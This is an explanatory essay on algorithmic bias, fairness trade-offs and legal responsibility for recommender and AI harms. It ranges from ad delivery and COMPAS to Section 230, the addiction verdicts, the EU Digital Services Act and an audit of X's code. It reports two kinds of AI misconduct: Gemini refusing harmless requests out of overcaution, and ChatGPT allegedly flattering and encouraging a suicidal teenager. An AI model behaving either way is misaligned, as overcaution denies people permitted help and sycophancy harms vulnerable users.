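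The restricted tool could still use people's activity on the site, and many weak clues together make a strong one. Suppose men and women use a site in equal numbers, and 60 per cent of a certain page's followers are women. The odds that a follower is a woman are 1.5 to 1. If someone follows ten such pages and the clues are independent, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. Real clues overlap, so each adds less, but a platform has far more than ten of them.

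Facebook's tool did what the settlement required, and Sapiezynski and colleagues did not think Facebook had built it incorrectly, but it still found people like those on the list. When the researchers supplied a list of Facebook's own employees, as an employer looking for similar candidates might, the audience consisted heavily of men aged 25 to 34.

Deleting the data also makes bias harder to measure. An auditor who has no record of people's race has to infer it, for example from surnames and addresses. If an audience is 70 per cent black and 30 per cent white, and the inference is right 80 per cent of the time for each group, the audience will appear to be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent black, so its skew from an even split will appear to be 12 percentage points instead of 20. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that such errors can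 make an audit miss a skew, and proposes a way to adjust for them.

### Two reasonable definitions that conflict

A developer who keeps the data must still decide what a fair result would be. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. The program's developer replied that such a rating was right about equally often for both groups, and both claims were broadly correct.

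Alexandra Chouldechova explained how this can happen in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). For any yes-or-no prediction,

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is the share of people who are not true cases that the program flags. In the formula, *p* is the group's base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and FNR is the share of true cases that the program misses. The formula follows from counting people. The program correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − *p*, the share of the group who are not true cases, gives the false positive rate.

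The table applies it to two groups of 2,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases (base rate) | 1,000 (50%) | 400 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Share of flagged people who are true cases | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. The developer could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 280 people in group B instead of 70, but then only half the flags in group B would be correct.

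Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for programs that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They start from calibration, which means that among people with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent are true cases, whichever group they belong to. The scores in a group must then add up to its number of true cases. If *y* is the average score of the true cases and *x* the average score of everyone else,

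*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, so *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

If *y* is 0.6 in both groups, *x* is 0.4 in the group with a 50 per cent base rate and 0.1 in the group with a 20 per cent base rate. The two groups can have the same *x* and *y* only if their base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect (*y* = 1 and *x* = 0).

### Can the conflict be softened?

The proofs rule out exact equality, but a small difference may be tolerable. If the base rates were 22 and 20 per cent instead of 50 and 20, the false positive rates in the example would be 4.9 and 4.4 per cent. Better predictions also reduce the difference. With the original base rates, a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05 would lower the false positive rates to 5 and 1.25 per cent.

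How much each definition of fairness matters also depends on the use. A false positive may keep a defendant in jail, so unequal false positive rates between groups are a serious injustice. In a hospital, a false positive gives a fairly healthy person some extra care, and it matters much more whether the program misses sick people in one group more often than in the other.

A more fundamental reply is that the base rates may be wrong. Courts don't know who reoffends, only whom the police arrest or prosecutors charge. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in group A and only two in five in group B. The records will show base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and the conflict in the table will come entirely from the policing. This is a good reason to distrust a program trained on arrests, but the developer can't work out how to correct it without knowing how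 many reoffenders the police missed, which nobody recorded. Some differences in base rates are also real, such as higher rates of illness among people who live in worse conditions.

Even when base rates are equal, calibrated scores can still lead to unequal treatment. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that people in a group whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. For example, two groups of 100 patients might each include 20 who will become seriously ill. In the first group, the program gives 20 patients a risk of 80 per cent and the other 80 a risk of 5 per cent. It has little information about the second group, so it gives everyone there a risk of 20 per cent. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but a hospital that offers help to anyone above 50 per cent will choose 20 people from the first group and nobody from the second.

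### Removing a label

When the harmful output is a single word, a company can delete the word. Google did this after its Photos app labelled a black software engineer, Jacky Alciné, and his friend as gorillas in 2015. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that, eight years later, the app still could not find pictures of gorillas. It is unclear whether the label has returned since. Google still blocks some words in the app. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found that searches for "cannabis" or "marijuana" returned no results, even in places where the drug is legal.

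Google's decision to remove the label is defensible, because at the company's scale even a very rare mistake of this kind would insult many people, while the label only helps a few users find their zoo pictures faster. But removing a label doesn't make the software any better at recognizing black people's faces, so any other mistakes it makes about them will continue. This fix also works only when somebody can identify the offending output, which nobody could do for the skewed job ads.

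### Adjusting the bids

Meta's correction for ads is much more ambitious. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to settle a US Justice Department case. The system is meant to make the people who see an ad resemble the people who were eligible to see it. According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta launched it for American housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit ads that October.

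"Variance" here is the share of an ad's showings that would have to move from one group to another for the audience that sees the ad to match the eligible audience. If women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience and receive 40 per cent of the showings, the variance is 10 per cent. When the software detects such a gap, it applies a multiplier that raises the advertiser's bids for users who probably belong to the under-served group and lowers them for others.

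*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta (2023), describes how the company adjusts the bids. The model that makes the adjustments never receives a user's sex or race. It receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and the direction of the current gap, and it has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to narrow that gap. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It uses sex and estimated race only to calculate totals for each ad, and adds random noise to protect individuals. In a two-week test, the best version cut the number of ads with a variance above 10 per cent by 76 per cent for gender and 54 per cent for race.

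*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used sex and race directly. It apparently succeeds for the same reason that Special Ad Audiences failed. People's activity reveals enough about their sex and race for software to favour a group without being told who belongs to it.

The earlier example of a careers site that bid 20 cents for everyone shows why such a correction costs money. Suppose the system multiplies the site's bids by 0.7 for men and 1.25 for women.

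| | Bid for men | Men reached | Bid for women | Women reached | Total cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 20 cents | 4 | 20 cents | 2 | 60 cents | 10.0 cents |
| With correction | 14 cents | 3 | 25 cents | 3 | 67 cents | 11.2 cents |

The audience is now balanced, but the site has replaced a man who cost 15 cents to reach with a woman who cost 22 cents. If it had only 60 cents to spend, it could no longer reach six people.

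### What outside tests of Meta's system found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads with a budget of $20 each. They declared one ad in each pair a housing ad, which switches on Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). In all 18 tests on race, the variance was above 10 per cent without VRS and below 10 per cent with it. There was less to correct for gender, since the variance was already below 5 per cent without VRS in 15 of 18 tests.

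These results may slightly overstate how well the system works. The researchers could not see the eligible audience that Meta uses as its target, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with VRS, and any one of those ads will naturally be close to that average. Still, the drop in racial variance was consistent across six different ads.

Ads corrected with VRS also reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02 per cent more. In four of six tests of an ad for a hair product, which Facebook would otherwise show mostly to black women, both groups saw the ad less often. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it makes a distribution more equal without making anyone better off.

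The target itself has weaknesses. It counts showings instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would count as balanced. It also gives each ad equal weight, however many times it is shown. The settlement required a racial variance of at most 10 per cent for 81 per cent of the larger housing ads, which leaves Meta free to choose the other 19 per cent. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political ads that the largest 19 per cent could account for 79 per cent of all showings. They have no evidence that Meta has exploited this, but a company could meet the target while leaving most showings uncorrected.

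VRS also seems to do less where no settlement requires it. When the researchers declared the hair ad a housing ad, 43 to 44 per cent of its audience was black. When they declared it a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, not far below the 60 to 65 per cent without VRS. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, so it suggests a problem but does not establish one.

According to Austin, an outside reviewer confirmed that Meta had met its targets for housing ads. But the reviewer, whom Meta pays, works from totals that Meta supplies and receives no information about costs. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

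### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a cruder method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for black women, black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Much of the cost of VRS therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

But most advertisers could not copy the experiment. Meta forbids American advertisers to target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. The rule is meant to stop a landlord from excluding women, for example, but it also stops an employer from reserving half its budget for women. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers.

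Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried budget splitting in a real campaign. An American state agency was using Google to advertise help for small businesses. It wanted to reach men and women equally because women owned fewer businesses, but Google had shown the ads more often to users it labelled male. The obvious correction was to run one campaign for men and one for women. However, Google can't assign a gender to everyone, and advertisers can't target the "unknown" users directly, so two separate campaigns would have excluded them. Poor people, who leave fewer traces online, and non-binary people are more likely to be in this group.

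The researchers designed a split that still included users whose gender was unknown. It reduced the skew and cost less than targeting every group separately, but more than ignoring gender. Their work also shows how correcting for one group can exclude another that nobody was measuring.

### When a correction goes too far

Developers can easily change whom an image generator depicts, which creates the opposite problem from a careers ad. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

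Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, because Gemini's users come from all over the world. Its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said Google had not intended Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, and he would not promise that it would never produce offensive results again.

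This is a company's account of its own mistake, without figures or experiments, but it is consistent with the pictures. The first cause is also easy to understand. A generator that draws almost every judge as a man needs correcting, and more variety will improve its pictures of "a judge", "a nurse" and "a football player". A developer who tested only requests like these would see only improvement. The same correction makes pictures of "a German soldier in 1943" worse, because they should match the historical record.

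Even for a picture of a judge, the right answer isn't obvious. Women are about a third of American judges, so a generator could draw a woman a third of the time, half the time to avoid discouraging girls, or in the proportion found in the user's country. Each is defensible, and Google would have to make a choice like this for millions of different requests. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before launches, according to Michigan Public (2024). Testing can catch plainly false pictures, but it can't show which of several reasonable answers is right.

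### Replacing cost with illness

The hospital program that underestimated black patients' needs is the most encouraging case. The program had never used race, so removing it could not have helped. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a version on the hospital's data to predict the number of chronic illnesses instead of cost, the share of black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent.

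The researchers also contacted the program's developer, which confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a measure that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The result comes from a calculation on past records, and the paper does not report what happened to patients afterwards. The new measure may also hide some bias, because the records include an illness only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and black patients had more trouble getting to a doctor.

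Several things made this bias easier to correct than the others. The hospital already agreed that it wanted to find the sickest patients, so nobody had to choose between definitions of fairness. Its records contained a better measure of each patient's illness than cost. They also included race, so the researchers could check the result. The developer was willing to cooperate, and no bidders were competing for the patients. An advertising platform has no comparable record of which women would have wanted a job whose ad they never saw.

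## Who is responsible for an outcome that nobody chose?

We usually blame people for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, what would happen and could have prevented it. The hospital program's bias came from one decision, which its developer could reverse. When a teenager's feed fills up with dieting videos, however, several groups each have only partial control over the feed, and none of them sees the whole result.

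| Group | What they control | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Which reactions the system predicts and how much each counts | What this teenager's feed contains |
| Video makers | Their own videos | How many similar videos she has already seen |
| Advertisers | Their bids and target audience | Which videos keep that audience watching |
| The teenager | What she watches and skips | How each choice changes tomorrow's feed |

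The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Many people had contributed to the accidents, and Nissenbaum feared that in such cases nobody would answer for the harm.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines make the problem worse. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, so we can blame the maker for a bad design and the operator for careless use. A machine that keeps learning from its surroundings develops rules that nobody wrote. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve the blame for what it does. A recommender that retrains on its users' clicks fits his description well.

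His argument is more convincing for a single outcome than for the system as a whole. Nobody at the platform could have predicted what this teenager would see on a particular day, but somebody decided to release a system they couldn't fully predict, and the company still chooses to run it.

### Foreseeing a type of harm

In 1944 the Supreme Court of California ruled for Gladys Escola, a waitress injured when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. Justice Roger Traynor argued in a separate opinion that the bottler should pay even if nobody could prove carelessness. He reasoned that the company, unlike its customers, could anticipate such accidents and guard against them, and that it could spread the cost of injuries across everything it sold. This reasoning did not require anyone at the plant to know which bottle would explode. American courts later adopted much of it for defective products.

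The argument gets stronger with scale. Take the invented chatbot that gives one harmful answer per million conversations, and 1.2 billion conversations a week. The chance of a week without a single harmful answer is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,200,000,000 ≈ e^−1,200

which is zero for all practical purposes. The company can't tell which conversation will go wrong, but it can be certain that some will, and it earns money from all of them.

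However, a carmaker also knows that some of its cars will kill people, and we don't blame it for every crash. "Some harm will occur" is too broad a prediction to make anyone responsible. A type of harm has to be specific enough for the company to do something about it, at a reasonable cost. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

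where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. In the earlier T-shirt example, reading the word list would have cost $5. If there was even a one in ten chance of an offensive slogan doing $1,000 of damage, the expected loss was $100, and the seller should have read the list. For the teenager's feed, nobody has good figures for *P* or *L*, and *B* includes the harmless videos that a cautious platform would hide from everyone else.

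Traynor's bottler would also have to pay without having done anything shameful. A company can likewise owe compensation for a harm even if none of its engineers deserves blame. This seems to me the best reply to Matthias, because it does not dispute his point about blame and still lets the injured person claim compensation from somebody.

### Section 230 and recommendations

American law has mostly protected platforms from such claims. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Congress didn't want to punish services for moderating, so in 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The law is older than the ranked feed, so it doesn't settle whether a recommendation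 counts as somebody else's information or as the platform's own act.

In 2023 the Supreme Court considered two cases about whether platforms were liable for terrorist attacks. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a student murdered in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the family of a man murdered in an Istanbul nightclub made a similar claim against Twitter, Google and Facebook. The Court unanimously rejected the Istanbul claim because the companies had not knowingly helped the attack. It described their algorithms as "agnostic" about content because they matched any content with any user likely to want it. Critics of engagement ranking regard this indifference as the problem, but it helped the companies win. The Court thought the Paris claim would fail for much the same reason, and so, as Bekavac and Mayer note, it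 declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

A ten-year-old girl died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok had shown her a video of the challenge on her For You page. In August 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that choosing videos for that page was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not block her mother's suit. The court added that TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's videos if the girl had found the video by searching. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether TikTok was to blame for her death.

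The appeals court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the month before that treated some curation of feeds as a platform's own speech. The Supreme Court did not decide whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of the platform's own. On this reasoning, the less a company chooses, the weaker the argument that the feed is its speech, and the better its chance of immunity. The appeals court avoided this problem by pointing out that TikTok also used data such as the user's age.

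Another appeals court disagreed with that approach in 2025. In *M.P. v. Meta*, it held that Section 230 blocked a claim that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Whether Section 230 protects a recommendation can therefore depend on where in the United States a victim's family sues.

### Verdicts and settlements over design

Many plaintiffs now avoid the question by suing over features that the company built itself. In an early success, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after their sons died in a speeding car. They argued that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The court let the case proceed because the claim concerned Snap's product and not anyone's post. Lawyers make the same argument about autoplay, notifications and endless feeds.

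On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. The verdict was for $6 million, according to the headline of Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. It came a day after another verdict in New Mexico, where the state had sued Meta, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles judge upheld the verdict in June. Meta then appealed, and AP (2026) reports that the company disputes that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. YouTube appealed a few days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing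 jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The verdict concerns one person, so it doesn't establish how many other users the same features have harmed, and an appeal court may still overturn it. It also shows that whether anyone chose a harm depends on how the harm is described. Nobody chose the videos this woman saw as a child, but people at both companies chose how the feeds worked. Defendants can reply that an endless feed of dull videos would addict nobody, so a claim about design is partly a claim about other people's videos. I find that reply fairly strong for harms such as eating disorders, where the subject of the videos matters, and weaker for lost sleep.

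Most of the other big cases have ended without a verdict. In August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general less than ten days into a trial in Oakland. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the payment at $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and claims by individuals and school districts continue.

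The settlement changes the product more than the Los Angeles verdict did. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed, and Meta will hide their like counts by default. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) adds that teenagers can't turn off the daily time limits and that the apps will block teenagers at night by default. The settlement leaves endless scrolling in place. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and staff, but Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If he is right, outside researchers won't learn whether the changes worked.

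A second Los Angeles trial would have given another jury's view, but Meta settled with the plaintiff on 30 October, during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

### The chatbot suits

A chatbot's developer will probably find it harder to rely on Section 230, because the chatbot writes its answers itself rather than passing on what other users provided. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during oral argument in *Gonzalez*, though his remark was not a ruling.

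The best-known suit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model he used, without adequate safety testing. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

Many more suits have followed, and their claims are also allegations. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the Raine case, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California by October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix report that courts have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding. The group then filed several more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, which Tech Justice Law (2026) attributes to OpenAI's negligence. Florida sued in June and eight other states sued in October, so nine state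 courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This is a good answer to whether OpenAI foresaw this attack, but a weaker one to whether it should have expected some users to discuss violence and some answers to encourage them.

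The eight states mostly avoid that dispute. They mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not. Because the company chose its own advertising, the states can win on this claim without showing that anyone at OpenAI chose a particular harmful answer. They also present the sycophancy of some models as a way to build dependency, whereas OpenAI has described the GPT-4o episode as a mistake in training.

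### Europe's duty to look

A law that punishes only companies that knew about a harm gives them a reason not to investigate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to investigate. They can break the Act by failing to study a risk, even if nobody can prove that it harmed a particular person.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main factors in recommendations in plain language |
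| 34 | Assess the systemic risks of the service, including its recommender |
| 35 | Reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 38 | Offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Explain the recommender to regulators on request, and give approved researchers the data they need to study systemic risks |

Article 38 doesn't require a chronological feed. A platform could also comply by showing everyone the same popular videos.

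In the newest case on recommender design, the Commission announced on 6 November 2026 its preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaks the Act because it can draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of the videos' subjects. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

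*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they prefer and stop relying on viewing time. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. It had also rejected preliminary findings in February about addictive design, including endless scrolling. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of global turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that TikTok's parent company hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

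A TikTok feed can harm people even if every video in it follows the platform's rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company's 2025 risk report deals with this harm. TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm people's well-being. Its main remedy is software that avoids showing many similar videos in a row, but the report doesn't disclose how much repetition the software allows. TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its remedies and medium afterwards, but these ratings cover a whole category of risks, from excessive use to dangerous challenges.

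Isola's most telling criticism is that TikTok supports the lower rating partly with the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. Suppose a teenager sees 200 videos a day, 60 of them about sadness, and one of the 60 breaks the rules on self-harm. Removing that video leaves 59 about sadness, while a limit of one sad video in every ten would leave 20. Removal figures don't show whether such a limit exists or works. To judge that, the Commission would need to know how often users see one sad video after another, with and without the software.

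In December 2025 the European Commission issued a final decision against X, fining it €120 million over its paid checkmark, its archive of advertisements and its failure to give researchers data. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the decision did not concern ranking.

### Thirteen dead ends in X's code

X has gone further than the Act requires by publishing much of its recommender's code. In November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer reported what outsiders can learn from the code. Only one of the 176 algorithm audits in a review they cite had read the source code, and that audit did not cover a recommender.

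The audit covered the repository "twitter/the-algorithm" as it stood after the September 2025 update. It did not cover the rewritten system that X published in a separate repository in January 2026.

The repository has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the software and data behind it. They checked that the current feed uses each component, because X had left old code in place. Without this check, they would have mistaken 36 settings in abandoned code for gaps in the live system. They recorded a dead end wherever the trail led to something X had not released, and sorted the 13 they found by how much an outsider can see.

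| Tier | What an outsider can see | Dead ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its settings | 0 | The 48-hour age limit (no dead end) |
| II | The rule, but not its settings | 3 | The 30 ranking weights |
| III | That the software calls a component, but not how the component works | 6 | The main ranking model |
| IV | Only a name | 4 | The list of "evergreen" posts |

Ranking was hard to inspect because the model that predicts users' reactions runs on a separate service. The published code sends that service information about a post and receives 15 probabilities. All the weights in the published formula are set to zero, so as released it would give every post the same score.

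X's filtering is harder to inspect than it was in 2023. Four filters can remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The filters' code is simple and public, but X hasn't published its instructions to Grok or the definition of spam Grok uses. The filters are off in the published settings, and outsiders can't tell whether X has turned them on.

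Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that decide ranking and filtering fall into the two least inspectable tiers. This slightly overstates the case, since their own tables put the ranking weights in tier II and the age limit in tier I. But their main point holds, because a known formula is of little use without the predictions that go into it. X has since published weights for its newer system, which fills one comparable gap, but outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the published code.

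### What reading the code can prove

The paid checkmark shows both the value and the limits of published code. In 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Someone had written those numbers, so the code was good evidence that Twitter had chosen to favour paying users. By 2025 that rule no longer ran, and the ranking model instead receives the author's checkmark as one of many inputs. The model may have learned to favour paying users, penalise them or ignore the checkmark, and the code doesn't show which.

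If X also released the model, an auditor could score the same post with and without a checkmark and measure the difference. If the model favoured the checkmark, the auditor still wouldn't know why. Readers might like those posts more. Or the old rule might have given paying users more views and followers in 2023, and the model might have learned from the clicks that followed. In that case, X's earlier choice would still affect the scores through the training data, even though X had deleted the rule.

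Published code can prove that a company wrote a rule, but the absence of a rule doesn't prove that the system treats people equally. A teenager's feed can show her dieting videos even if the code never mentions dieting, because what she sees also depends on the videos people upload, her own clicks and those of users like her. An auditor would need records of those uploads and clicks, as well as the complete code, to reconstruct her feed. With Grok, the auditor would also need the labels X stored at the time, because the model might label the same post differently on a second run.

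To find out whether the ranking was responsible, an auditor would need records of what similar teenagers saw under different, randomly assigned rankings. Platforms run such experiments on their own users, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request data relevant to systemic risks. The results would also help determine blame by showing what the company already knew.
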